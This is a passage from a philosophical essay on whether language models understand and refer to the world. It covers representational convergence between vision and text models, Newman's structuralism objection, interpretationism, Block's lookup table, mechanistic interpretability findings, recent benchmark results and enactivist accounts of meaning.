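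That vision model was trained on images that people had sorted into named categories, which may have made it more like a language model. But another vision model, trained only to fill in missing patches of images, still reached about 55%. Li and colleagues argue that vision and language models resemble each other because both model the world, which they say is the only source the two share. But the training data for both also reflects human interests, since people decide what to photograph as well as what to write about.

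Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a bolder version in 2024, the *Platonic representation hypothesis*. It predicts that as networks improve, they converge on a shared representation of reality, whatever kind of data they learn from. Their main test used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image-caption pair, they found the ten nearest images in a vision model's representations and the ten nearest captions in a language model's, then measured how many pairs the two lists had in common.

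Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the test with far more items to choose from. The overlap was 0.135 with 1,024 items, or between one and two shared neighbours out of ten, and fell to 0.008 with 15 million. The drop is partly because ten neighbours out of 15 million is a much finer test, and the overlap held steady when they enlarged the neighbourhood in proportion to the collection. So the models agree about broad categories but not about details. Given a car, a vision model may pick another car in the same pose, while a language model picks a caption about the same make of car.

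The newest results renew support for part of the hypothesis. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, found that language models' scores on a general knowledge test correlated with their agreement with a vision model at 0.66 when the captions were clean and informative, but at 0.46 with Wikipedia's short, noisy captions. The overlap between text and image models rose above 0.3 on the better captions, still well below the 0.5 or so for two models of the same kind. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) found that images people prefer for a caption also lie closer to that caption in a language model's space.

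Two networks can be similar without having learned the same thing. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models and found that untrained ones, with random weights, were more alike than trained ones (0.864 against 0.612). Some of their similarity therefore comes from a shared design. A shared design can't explain why the vector for pictures of lemons lands near the word "lemon", since nothing in a random network would put it there. On the evidence so far, training on text gives a model a coarse version of the structure that another model gets from images.

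### Turning the colour ring

That structure may not be enough to make the model's states *about* colours. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman raised a problem for Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the physical world. If any relation may count, any collection with enough members has any structure you like. So if we know only that the world has a certain structure, we know little more than how many things it contains. Putnam later argued that one can systematically change what all our words refer to and leave every true sentence true.

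A small example shows the difficulty. Arrange red, orange, yellow, green, blue and purple in a ring, number them from 0 to 5, and let the only relation be "next to". A model has six states, *s*₀ to *s*₅, in a ring of their own. We would like *s*₀ to stand for red, *s*₁ for orange, and so on. But for any whole number *k*, we could instead use the assignment

$$f_k(s_i) = c_{(i+k) \bmod 6}$$

where *c*₀ is red and *c*₅ is purple. With *k* = 2, *s*₀ stands for yellow, and its neighbours stand for green and orange, which are indeed next to yellow. There are six such rotations, and each can also run the other way round the ring. Structure therefore rules out 708 of the 720 possible assignments and is powerless to choose among the remaining twelve.

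Patel and Pavlick's experiment found something similar in a real model, GPT-3. In the rotated condition, GPT-3 matched colour words to the rotated colours as easily as to the true ones. The relations it had learned did not measurably favour the true assignment, so the examples in the prompt had to determine which assignment it used.

Real colours are less symmetrical than the ring, which rules out some assignments. Suppose that orange and yellow look more alike than any other neighbours, and that *s*₁ and *s*₂ are closer together than any other neighbouring states. Then every rotation fails except the one that leaves everything in place, and only one reversal still works, which swaps orange with yellow, red with green, and blue with purple. If yellow is also the closest of the six to white, and *s*₂ is the closest to the model's state for white, that reversal fails too and one assignment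 is left.

Language is full of such irregularities. In *It's a (Blind) Match!*, Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025) tried to match image vectors with word vectors using only the distances within each set, without any paired examples. Li and colleagues had tried this and failed, but Schnaus and colleagues succeeded in many cases. Koepke and colleagues point out that the data sets used had only about a hundred categories.

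Blind matching shows which picture goes with which word once someone has decided that the words should go with pictures. It doesn't explain why the states represent colours. Six towns on a ring road could have the same uneven spacing as the six colours. A richer structure makes such coincidences rarer, but Newman's objection doesn't depend on coincidence. We can pair six pebbles with the six colours and call two pebbles "neighbours" whenever their colours are neighbours. This relation is contrived, but it has the same structure as the relation between the colours.

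Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, replies that the correspondences in language models are not trivial, because the measure of distance between vectors is fixed in advance and the relations in a model of the world must be ones people can recognise, such as distance or time. But even with that measure fixed, someone can still choose a relation among the pebbles. Requiring recognisable relations excludes the pebbles but not the towns. That requirement also makes content depend on what people find recognisable, which is awkward if the aim is to show that a model's states have content without an interpreter.

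### When a correspondence does some work

Williams agrees that structural correspondences are easy to find, but argues that one counts only when the system *exploits* it. First, the system's processing must be sensitive to the relation between its states. Slight differences in colour between neurons might happen to mirror something in the world, but nothing in the brain responds to them. Second, the correspondence must help to explain why the system succeeds at its tasks. Distances in a frog's neural activity might by chance match distances among asteroids in a remote galaxy, but this would not explain how the frog catches flies.

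This gives a reason to prefer one assignment for the ring. If someone asks a model the colour of a ripe lemon and it answers "yellow" by way of *s*₂, the answer is right because lemons are yellow. Neither the turned assignment nor the towns help explain that success. The structural theory avoids Newman's objection by appealing to what the system is supposed to do, much as teleosemantics uses selection to choose among contents.

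Some evidence suggests that models are sensitive to relations between vectors. Williams cites an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, who extracted the vector that a model added in going from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When they added the same vector while the model was processing "China", the output moved towards "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, and success with capitals does not show that models also use the relations between colours.

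Success is harder to define for a system that only takes in and produces text. For example, "Sydney" can be a good prediction of what people write but is the wrong answer to a question about Australia's capital. Like Coelho Mollo and Millière, Williams uses the training history to determine which task counts, so a model that has only been pretrained succeeds when it predicts text well.

The task alone still doesn't determine which structure the model exploits. A purely pretrained model might use the real pattern of countries and capitals as a step towards predicting text. To imitate someone who is bad at geography, for example, it might start from the right capital and then change it. But the colour geometry that Abdou and colleagues found might be a side effect. The model may exploit only a match between its vectors and the *use* of colour words, which happens to mirror how colours look.

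Williams proposes an experiment to separate these possibilities, using cases where word statistics don't match facts about the world. For example, "Nigeria" may well occur more often with "Lagos" than with the capital, Abuja. Researchers could adjust the model's activations to fit either the real capitals or the word statistics more closely, and see which change improves its performance more. In a 2023 study, Chen and colleagues did something similar with the locations of cities. Pushing activations away from a city's true coordinates made two models much worse at naming its country, and pushing them closer helped slightly. But those models had only been pretrained, so Williams thinks accuracy was the wrong standard for them. The study also did not test how fitting activations to word statistics would affect performance.

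The proposed experiment would be most informative about capitals and other subjects on which people often write misleading things. It would be much less informative about colour if people's use of colour words closely matches how colours look, because the two adjustments would then be almost the same. Williams concludes that it is a serious possibility, but not yet established, that text-only models represent the world.

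### Inference and reference together

Søgaard is more confident. The paper distinguishes *inferential semantics*, which concerns relations between pieces of text, from *referential semantics*, which relates words to the world, and compares five positions:

- Models have neither kind (Searle, and Bender and Koller).
- They have only inferential semantics (Piantadosi and Hill).
- They have both, and their internal structure gives them reference.
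- They have both, and get reference from the community whose words they use (Mandelkern and Linzen).
- They have inferential semantics, and gain reference only through human feedback (Coelho Mollo and Millière).

Søgaard defends a sixth view, that models have both kinds of semantics with or without feedback, and that reference has internal as well as external sources. Internal structure is the more natural source of reference for colour words, while a history of use is more natural for proper names.

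The argument for inferential semantics in models is that they are too small to memorise most of their training data, so they have to learn generalisations, such as "cars are vehicles". This is convincing, at least if it is enough for a model to infer that someone who bought a car bought a vehicle.

Søgaard argues against the view that reference requires feedback by imagining a model so good that fine-tuning changes none of its weights. On that view, the fine-tuned model would refer to things and the identical original would not. Søgaard finds this absurd, though Coelho Mollo and Millière accept much the same result for their twins. Another example counts against relying on the community alone. Two models trained on the same texts complete "Benny slams the" with "door", one because of the word "slams" and the other because it associates doors with Benny. The first seems to understand better,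 even though the words have the same history for both.

The case for reference rests on the studies that align text with images, and on programs that build bilingual dictionaries by matching the geometry of two languages without translated examples. Søgaard says these results support *weak* referential semantics, a relation between a model's states and some other representation of the world, rather than the *strong* kind, a relation to the world itself. A sceptic can accept the weak kind, because even if the word vector for "lemon" lines up with a vector computed from photographs, something still has to make the second vector about lemons. For the vision model, that could be the light that travelled from lemons to a camera, but the text-only model has the matching geometry without that connection.

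Søgaard also holds that models already use these correspondences, because models whose structure is closer to that of other representations tend to perform better. The correlation Herbst and colleagues found with general knowledge fits this claim, although they found no significant correlation with scores on mathematics problems. But learning more about how people use words could by itself improve both a model's structural similarity and its performance, and a correlation can't rule that out. Showing that the match with the world itself improves the answers would take an intervention of the kind Williams describes.

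## The view that understanding is competence of the right kind

Some philosophers think that understanding a subject means being able to answer new questions about it, notice mistakes and work out what follows. They think the same standard should apply to machines, but disagree about whether a machine's inner workings matter too.

### Beliefs that explain behaviour

Daniel Dennett thought that whether a system has beliefs depends on how it behaves. You could predict a chess computer's next move by studying its program, but it is far easier to suppose that it wants to win, believes its queen is in danger and will respond sensibly. Dennett called this the *intentional stance*. If the stance reliably predicts a system's behaviour in detail, he saw no further question about whether the system really has beliefs.

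Goldstein and Levinstein group Dennett with Donald Davidson as *interpretationists*, who hold that a system has beliefs and desires if these best explain its behaviour, whatever is going on inside it. On this view, beliefs and desires must be attributed together. Suppose an AI agent looks up trains to Paris, finds the morning one full and books the afternoon one. We can explain this by saying that it wanted to get its user to Paris and believed the morning train had no seats. The belief alone doesn't explain the booking, since an agent that wanted to keep its user at home would have stopped looking.

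Explaining behaviour in this way settles what a belief is about no better than training history does. Suppose a base model names Australia's capital as "Sydney" in casual chat and "Canberra" in an atlas. We can make equally good sense of this by supposing that it knows Australia's capital or that it knows only what different writers would write.

Goldstein and Levinstein think the most serious threat to this approach is instability. A slight change in the wording of a prompt can change a model's behaviour a great deal, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing one goal by various means. One could treat each conversation as a separate agent, so that the agent playing chess in one needn't share the goals of the agent writing a poem in another. Or one could suppose that a single goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all of the model's behaviour, and that the model doesn't always say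 what it believes. The second reply is risky because the reason for attributing goals was to predict behaviour, and the goal of pleasing the user doesn't help with that if it can explain anything the model does.

Goldstein and Levinstein also consider Grace Helton's argument that something counts as a belief only if its holder can change it in response to strong evidence. A model's weights stay fixed once training ends, so it might seem unable to meet this condition. They reply that its activations change with the prompt. If you tell a chatbot that the afternoon train has been cancelled, it will plan around that for the rest of the conversation, although it may not have the information in the next one.

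### Looking before theorising

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) defend the bolder conclusion that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent with beliefs, desires and plans. Their first premise is the observation that ChatGPT can understand and answer questions, such as what the capital of France is, make suggestions and correct its mistakes. Their second premise is that having these abilities implies having others. Anything that understands questions in English knows what English words mean, and anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it, and so has beliefs about it. Answering is also an action, actions require intentions, and anything with intentions has goals.

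Cappelen and Dever think it is backwards to start with a theory of understanding and then check whether models satisfy it, as most philosophers in this debate do. Biologists could find frogs long before they had a theory of what makes something a frog. Similarly, Mandarin speakers can find out whether Nora speaks Mandarin by talking to her, without first settling what a language is. Cappelen and Dever also argue that people are very good at telling what has a mind, and would be right well over 99% of the time if one had to put a number on it.

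They think people are speaking literally when they say that ChatGPT told them something. If you say that your refrigerator is angry and a friend asks whether refrigerators can really get angry, you take it back. But if you say that ChatGPT told you how to get from Heathrow to central London and your friend asks whether it really tells you things, you are more likely to describe the directions than take it back.

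Cappelen and Dever treat behaviour as evidence of a mind. Although their view sounds like Dennett's, they deny that having a mind *consists* in behaving a certain way. If you find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife, you have good evidence that Jones did it, even though he could be innocent. Likewise, they argue, the mere possibility of a system that talks sensibly without understanding anything doesn't weaken the evidence that ChatGPT understands.

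The problem with the 99% record is that people built it up on other people, dogs, trees and refrigerators, and among these only people hold conversations. Developers trained chatbots on human writing, so chatbots also hold conversations, which is the sign people rely on. Similarly, a cashier who has never misjudged a banknote will do so once someone prints counterfeits that pass her test. Cappelen and Dever reply to a related worry by pointing out that we readily attribute minds to fictional creatures with very different bodies. This shows that we don't judge by body shape, but we may still judge by language.

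Cappelen and Dever also point out that people soon saw through ELIZA, a simple chatbot of the 1960s, but have not seen through current models in the same way despite years of heavy use. This is some evidence that the models don't rely on a simple trick, because long conversations are good at exposing simple tricks, though they are less good at exposing complicated ones. A theory can also overturn an observation that everyone shares. People were once as confident at spotting fish as frogs, and many of them counted whales as fish. Cappelen and Dever accept that their starting point could turn out to be wrong in this way, so what goes on inside the models could matter after all.

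### "It's just autocomplete"

Cappelen and Dever are more convincing when they criticise sceptics, many of whom describe how a language model works and conclude that it is "just" autocomplete or statistics. This does not follow, because a thing that fits one description can also fit others. A hundred-dollar bill is dyed linen and cotton, but it is also worth a hundred dollars. The mistake is close to the "redescription fallacy" that Millière and Buckner identified.

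A more careful sceptic might add that text prediction explains everything the system does. Cappelen and Dever reply that if "everything" includes understanding questions, the sceptic has admitted that the system understands them, and if it doesn't, the sceptic has assumed what was in dispute.

This is too quick, because the sceptic has a third option. They can say that prediction explains all the behaviour that made us suspect understanding, and so removes the reason to suspect it. Arguments like this are sometimes very good. In the early 1900s a horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof, until the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans stopped tapping when the questioner's posture changed. Once people knew that Hans was just reading posture, they had an excellent reason to stop crediting him with arithmetic.

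Pfungst's explanation of Hans was excellent because it predicted when Hans would fail, namely when the questioner did not know the answer. The claim that a language model "just predicts the next token" predicts no failures, because brilliant and stupid answers both consist of next tokens. A sceptic who wants to explain a language model as Pfungst explained Hans has to find the particular shortcut that produces its answers and show where that shortcut fails.

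### A table of all the answers

In 1981 Ned Block described a machine that converses by a simple shortcut, looking up its replies in a table. The table contains every possible conversation up to a certain length, with a sensible reply next to each. When you say something, the machine finds the conversation so far and prints the reply next to it.

It is easy to work out how big such a table would be. Suppose that a vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, and that the table covers only exchanges of 20 tokens, about the length of this sentence. There are 100,000 choices for each token, so the number of entries is

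$$100{,}000^{20} = (10^5)^{20} = 10^{100}$$

*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) gives 10⁴⁰⁰ entries for conversations of 100 words from a vocabulary of 10,000. By comparison, the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

Nobody could build Block's lookup table, but his point was about what we should say if it existed. Its conversation would be entirely sensible up to a fixed length, yet hardly anyone thinks it would understand a word. Its entries for "What is the capital of France?" and "Which country is Paris in?" are unconnected, so you could delete either one without affecting the other. If this is right, even perfect behaviour is not enough for understanding, and it also matters how the system produces its answers.

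This is a problem for Dennett, though he could say that the stance only needs to work for things that can actually exist. It is less of a problem for Cappelen and Dever, who already allow that their evidence could mislead. The size of the table helps them, because if a lookup table that converses well could not fit in the universe, then no actual system that converses well is a lookup table.

A language model isn't a lookup table. Most strings of 20 tokens are gibberish, so suppose that only ten tokens would make sense at each step. That still leaves 10²⁰ sensible strings, or a hundred million for every weight in a model with a trillion weights. Such a model may have memorised many passages, but it has to produce most of its replies by a method that needs less storage.

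Choi builds a definition of intelligence on this difference. It divides the logarithm of the number of independent outputs *N* that a system can produce by the length *C* of its full description in bits:

$$\mathcal{I} = \frac{\log_2 N}{C}$$

A times table for single digits has 100 entries of about 7 bits each, so its score is about 0.01. Extending the table to a hundred numbers by a hundred makes it a hundred times as long but only doubles the logarithm, so the score drops to about 0.0002. A program for long multiplication stays the same length however big the numbers get, so its score keeps rising. Choi says the program *knows* multiplication and the table has only memorised it. Choi also concludes that syntax is enough for meaning in any subject where we can specify which outputs are correct.

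The distinction is useful, but the conclusion about meaning goes too far. A pocket calculator also uses a general method, and Searle's objection that its symbols mean nothing to it still applies. Block's example of a lookup table also doesn't settle how to judge systems that fall between a table and a mathematician. A system can be far too small to store its answers and still rely on thousands of crude rules of thumb. Finding out which methods a trained network uses requires examining its internal workings.

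### Three kinds of understanding

Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to work out what computations a trained network performs. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) combine the field's findings with the old philosophical idea that to understand something is to grasp how its parts connect. They distinguish three kinds of understanding according to what is connected.

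*Conceptual understanding* connects the different appearances of one thing. The main example is a feature that researchers at Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from 2024. A feature is a direction in the space of activations. Individual neurons are hard to interpret because a model represents more features in a layer than the layer has neurons. The researchers therefore trained a second network to rewrite each pattern of activations as a combination of a few features from a very long list, then checked which inputs activated each feature.

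One feature responded strongly to the Golden Gate Bridge and only weakly to similar bridges. It also responded to descriptions that left out the name, to text in several languages and to pictures. When the researchers raised the feature's activation to ten times its normal maximum, Claude answered, when asked about its physical form, that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

The feature responds to pictures as well as descriptions, so it is hard to dismiss as a record of which words follow which. The steering result shows that the feature can affect what the model says, but it is weaker evidence about what the feature does in ordinary conversation, because the feature was set to ten times its normal maximum. Researchers still dispute how reliably this method finds the features that a model uses, because it can split one feature into several or pick up statistical artefacts.

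*State-of-the-world understanding* connects things with facts about them. Beckmann and Queloz compare the perceptron in each layer to a switchboard. When it receives the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, it can add features for being in San Francisco and for having opened in 1937. They base this on intervention experiments in which perceptrons were found to be mainly responsible for recalling facts, usually at the position of the subject's name. Lv and colleagues traced a step of this kind, from "France" to "Paris". For facts that change, Beckmann and Queloz cite a model trained on records of a board game, which tracks the state of the board during play.

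An encyclopedia also connects the bridge with San Francisco, but the model's link joins two features, so it can work for any description of the bridge that activates the first one. Such links can be limited to one direction, however. Goldstein and Levinstein mention the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned from its training texts that A is B may fail to give A when asked who or what B is. A person who knows that Joseph Strauss designed the bridge can usually say both who designed it and what Strauss designed, and we would doubt that someone had understood the fact if they couldn't.

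### Addition on a circle

The third kind, *principled understanding*, connects many facts by finding the rule behind them. Beckmann and Queloz's best example is a tiny one-layer transformer that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained on addition modulo 113. This is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock, which returns to 0 after 112. For example, 55 + 71 = 126, which is 13 more than 113, so the answer is 13. They trained the network only on examples, without giving it the rule.

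The network at first memorised the training examples, soon getting every one right but doing badly on sums it had not seen. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on the unseen sums jumped to nearly 100%. This happened only when training also penalised large weights, which favours compact solutions. The researchers switched off parts of the network at different stages and found that a general method had been forming for some time before the jump, which came when training cleared away the memorised answers.

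The method treats each number as an angle. In the simplest case, 113 steps make one full turn, so 55 is an angle of 175.2° and 71 is an angle of 226.2°. They add up to 401.4°, which is the same direction as 41.4°, the angle for 13. Angles wrap around automatically after a full turn, which avoids the awkwardness of doing this arithmetic on a number line.

A network has no protractor, but it can multiply and add. It represents the number *n* by the cosine and sine of its angle,

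$$\theta_n = \frac{2\pi k n}{113}$$

where *k* is the number of full turns that the circle makes for every 113 steps. It then combines the two inputs *a* and *b* by rules familiar from school trigonometry, such as

$$\cos(\theta_a + \theta_b) = \cos\theta_a \cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a \sin\theta_b$$

Finally, it gives each candidate answer *c* a score of cos(θₐ + θ_b − θ_c), which is highest when *c* is correct. With a single slow circle the right answer barely wins, because the cosine is nearly flat at its peak. A faster circle separates 13 from its neighbours but gives a high score to some distant number instead. The network solves this by adding up the scores from five circles with different speeds. Even two are enough to show why it works:

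| Candidate for 55 + 71 | Slow circle (*k* = 1) | Fast circle (*k* = 20) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (correct) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.000 |
| 12 | 0.998 | 0.443 | 1.441 |
| 30 | 0.586 | 0.998 | 1.584 |

Only the correct answer does well on both. So the network started by memorising but ended up with a method that covers all 12,769 possible sums, including those that were not in its training data.

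Beckmann and Queloz say that this circuit satisfies, at least functionally, the main conditions that philosophers place on explanatory understanding. It relies on real mathematical relations, brings many facts under one principle and extends to new cases. But a pocket calculator also does all of this. If the network understands addition and the calculator does not, the reason must be that the network found its method itself, while an engineer designed the calculator's. That is a respectable reason, since we also give more credit to a pupil who works out a rule than to one who follows instructions.

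Even so, the pupil can do much more with the rule than the network, which can't use it with a modulus of 12, count apples with it or explain why it works. The network clearly has one of the things that make up an understanding of addition. We also can't tell from its success whether its state for "55" is about a number, because the circles would work just as well if the inputs were hours or musical notes.

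### Many mechanisms at once

Large models usually combine several methods. When Claude 3.5 added 36 and 59, one mechanism estimated the sum at about 92, another computed that it ended in 95, and a third computed that its last digit was 5. Together they gave 95. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the same generation of model used one pathway that favoured sports in general and another that linked his name to basketball.

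Beckmann and Queloz call this a "motley mix" and compare a model to a huge committee whose members vary widely in expertise and seldom consult each other. Some mechanisms are principled, while others reproduce training text or follow superficial cues. They cite work by Merullo and colleagues that separated weights that matter for many inputs from those that matter for only a few. Removing the second group suppressed word-for-word recitation and made models worse at answering factual questions from memory, but left logical reasoning largely intact.

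Sound mechanisms do not always determine a model's output. Researchers found a circuit that handles syllogisms by their form. But when the premises are absurd, as in "All apples are vegetations. All vegetations are institutions", other mechanisms that respond to the subject matter can outweigh it, and the model becomes less likely to accept a valid conclusion. Beckmann and Queloz think people differ from models because, although we use shortcuts too, we can override them, and we look for a few principles that explain a great deal.

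The motley mix makes a model's understanding partial in some cases and just different from ours in others. The addition example shows only a difference, because an estimate and a pair of final digits are a good way to find a sum, and many people check a bill like this. The syllogism example shows a shortcoming, because the model has a mechanism for the right answer but fails to act on it. People do this too. Psychologists have known for decades that we are worse at recognising valid arguments when the conclusions are hard to believe. We say that such people have an incomplete grasp of logic, not that they have none, and it would be fair to say the same of the model.

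What happens when mechanisms disagree therefore matters much more than how many there are. A preference for simple principles helps people notice such conflicts, but it may not be the only thing that can. Developers now let models write out long chains of reasoning and run programs to check their results, which gives more chances to detect a bad shortcut. Beckmann and Queloz's evidence comes mostly from single answers by models from 2024 and earlier, so it does not show how often the better mechanism determines the answer in such a system.

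Their finding does make it harder to trust good behaviour. When a person answers twenty varied questions about bridges correctly, we assume that the answers all come from one body of knowledge, and that the twenty-first will be right too. A model might use a different mechanism for each answer. This weakens Cappelen and Dever's second premise, because the step from correct answers to knowledge relies on a pattern we learned from people.

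### Problems that nobody had solved

In *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, Masley (2026) observes that people who say AI can't really think tend to infer that it will fail whenever it has to reason through a case it hasn't seen before. Unlike most claims about understanding, this prediction can be tested directly, and the results of 2026 refute it.

AI systems solved a string of famous open problems in mathematics that year. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proved one of them, the cycle double cover conjecture. The conjecture is that in any network of points and links that stays connected when any one link is removed, you can choose closed loops so that every link lies on exactly two of them. Mathematicians had tried to prove this for decades, so the model had no existing proof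 to memorise. Nor could it have found one by trying strings of symbols at random. The number of possible strings grows as fast as Block's table, so something in the system had to steer it towards steps worth taking.

A proof is also good evidence of one kind of understanding. Each step has to use terms such as "loop" and "link" in valid inferences, so a system that produces long original proofs has mastered much of those terms' conceptual role. That may be most of what there is to understand about mathematical terms, but it is a much smaller part of understanding "Paris" or "lemon". Someone can therefore accept every proof and still think that models lack any connection to cities and fruit.

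Beckmann and Queloz, writing before these results, distinguished *crystallised* understanding, which training has fixed in place, from the *fluid* kind that can find a new principle on the spot. They thought language models were weak at the fluid kind, and a series of puzzles called ARC-AGI tests for it. The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, challenges systems "to adapt on the fly to novel interactive environments", according to ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*. Each environment is a small game whose rules and goal are not stated, so the player has to work out both.

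Scores have risen quickly, but they depend heavily on the *harness*, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. In July 2026, no leading model got past the first level of one game with the official harness. When OpenAI used a harness that let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its earlier reasoning, the model solved all six levels. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), 100% with a special one.

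Constantin's title overstates the point, because a harness that preserves a model's reasoning doesn't supply that reasoning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard harness also lets a model carry forward notes it selects. Still, a gap of 30 points or more shows that the competence belongs to the model together with its memory. Anyone who attributes understanding based on the higher score should attribute it to the combination.

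In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of language models, welcomes ARC Prize's finding that the system writes down a compact symbolic model of each new game, recording the current state and what each control does. A lookup table would not need such notes. Marcus adds that outsiders don't know how robust this ability is and know little about how the system works. Researchers could test whether the notes guide its play by altering one halfway through a game and checking whether the next moves fit the altered version.

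Ordinary office work has been harder in some ways. The research group Epoch AI gave models tasks that its own staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards it applies to people. In October the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In November Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including the two that led Epoch's index of benchmark scores, met the staff standard on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings.

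The models' failure to meet Epoch's standard doesn't show that they don't understand the work. Most people would fail to meet it too, and a fine mathematician may be hopeless at graphic design. Cappelen and Dever call this kind of mistaken inference the "performance–existence fallacy", and point out that small children give irrelevant answers and make things up, yet nobody doubts that they have minds. Hong and colleagues also note that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for the benchmarks. Part of the gap may therefore come from inflated benchmark scores.

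But the models' particular failure, missing which finding matters most, is relevant. If understanding a subject means grasping how its parts connect, then recognising the most important finding is a large part of it, and we would be less confident in a researcher who regularly missed the main result. This weakness is surprising in systems that can prove theorems, because in people the two abilities tend to go together. It would be less surprising if the models rely on what Beckmann and Queloz call a motley mix of mechanisms, since such a mix could work very well on one question and only moderately well on the next. However, nobody has yet traced the failures on Epoch's tasks to particular mechanisms, and a simpler explanation may be that software can check a model's proofs but can't judge which of ten findings a reader most needs to know.

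## The view that meaning needs something at stake for the system

Nothing bad happens to a language model when it overlooks the main finding of a study, because it has no reputation to lose or curiosity to satisfy. In 1979 John Haugeland wrote that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". He was thinking of programs meant to understand stories. People follow a story about betrayal by drawing on lives in which it matters whom they can trust, and Haugeland doubted that any number of facts about friendship could replace that.

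This is easy to accept as a remark about computers, but it leaves open why caring should have anything to do with aboutness. The best answer begins with creatures far simpler than readers of stories.

### A bacterium and its sugar

Many bacteria swim in a straight line for about a second, tumble on the spot, and set off again in a random direction. They are too small to compare the sugar at their two ends, so they compare the concentration now with that of a few seconds ago. They tumble less often while it is rising, so their random walk drifts towards the sugar. The bacterium absorbs the sugar and uses it to rebuild itself and keep swimming.

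Sucrose is food only in relation to a creature that can live on it; its molecular structure alone doesn't make it food. A bacterium that lives on sucrose must keep finding it or die. Francisco Varela and Evan Thompson concluded that the bacterium's way of living makes some surroundings better for it than others, and that more sugar is better for the bacterium regardless of what anyone else thinks. A drinks machine that accepts quarters has no such standard of its own. Its owners want quarters rather than metal slugs, but the machine runs equally well with either.

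Varela and Thompson took much of this from the philosopher Hans Jonas, whose book *The Phenomenon of Life* appeared in 1966. Unlike a stone, which remains the same stone by keeping the same matter, an organism remains itself only by constantly exchanging matter with its surroundings. Jonas saw a kind of freedom in this, because the organism's form does not depend on any particular matter, and a kind of need, because the organism can never stop the exchange. He thought that a thing that exists only through its own continual activity is concerned with its own existence. As Hverven (2021) explains, this reading of metabolism became a central inspiration for *enactivism*, the view that a creature's world gets its meaning from what the creature does to stay alive.

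Enactivists then had to say which systems qualify. Varela first proposed *autopoiesis*, the idea that a living thing is a network of processes that continually produces its own parts, including the boundary around them. Ezequiel Di Paolo found this insufficient because it explains the difference between being alive and dead, but not why more sugar should be better for an organism than less. He added *adaptivity*, an organism's capacity to detect that it is nearing the limits of what it can survive and act in time. Thompson agrees that self-production is not enough. Some chemical systems produce and repair their own boundary, but they have no metabolism and cannot adjust to their surroundings as a bacterium does.

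A language model has no such limits to stay within. Its weights do not decay when it predicts badly, and predicting well does not replenish its power supply. If the enactivists are right, the word "Paris" in its output can matter to the reader but not to the model.

### Function as self-maintenance

*The Interactivist Model*, by the philosopher and psychologist Mark Bickhard, gives a physical account of concern in a bacterium, which can otherwise sound like poetry. An atom is stable because breaking it up takes a lot of energy, and it can last in isolation. A candle flame lasts only while it receives wax and oxygen, but it helps to supply them. Its heat melts and vaporises the wax, and the rising air draws in fresh oxygen and carries off the waste. But the flame can do nothing but burn, so it cannot respond if the wax runs out. A bacterium can switch between swimming and tumbling, which lets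 it keep maintaining itself as conditions change.

On this account, a process serves a function when it helps keep such a system going. A heart has the function of pumping because the body's other processes depend on something in that position to pump, so a heart that stops has failed, regardless of its evolutionary history. Bickhard prefers this account to one that bases functions on a history of selection. When an organ first does something useful, it has not yet been selected for doing so, and selection can favour the organ's activity only because it is already useful. He concludes that selection-based theories, such as teleosemantics, assume the norm they were meant to explain.

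Like the atom, a language model's weights need no energy to persist, and they last for years on a disk with the power off. A running model needs constant electricity, but the data centre supplies it, much as a laboratory pump can keep a reaction going in a vat. Good answers attract customers, whose money pays for the electricity, but other people still do the maintenance. Wheat also flourishes because people like bread, but unlike the model, each wheat plant has to keep itself alive.

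Self-maintenance alone does not seem to be enough for meaning. A candle flame maintains itself, but nobody thinks it has made a mistake when a draught blows it out. Bickhard would agree, since he thinks a system also needs options to represent anything. But a machine can have options without maintaining itself. If the missing ingredient is concern, we need to know whether a bacterium is concerned about anything in a sense that does not involve feeling. Jonas thought we recognise concern in other organisms because we are organisms and know it from the inside. If concern is understood this way, the view is close to the one that ties aboutness to consciousness. If concern does not involve feeling, it seems to amount to self-maintenance plus options, and an engineer could in principle build a machine with both.

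*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), which builds on Bickhard's work, treats a representation as correct if acting on it helps to maintain the system, and incorrect if it doesn't. This doesn't work as an account of true and false beliefs. A patient's false belief that she will recover may help her live longer. A man may also drink himself to death because he correctly believes that there is whisky in the cupboard. Bickhard's own theory of content can avoid the problem, because on that theory an anticipation is true if an action turns out as expected.

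### Anticipating the results of one's own actions

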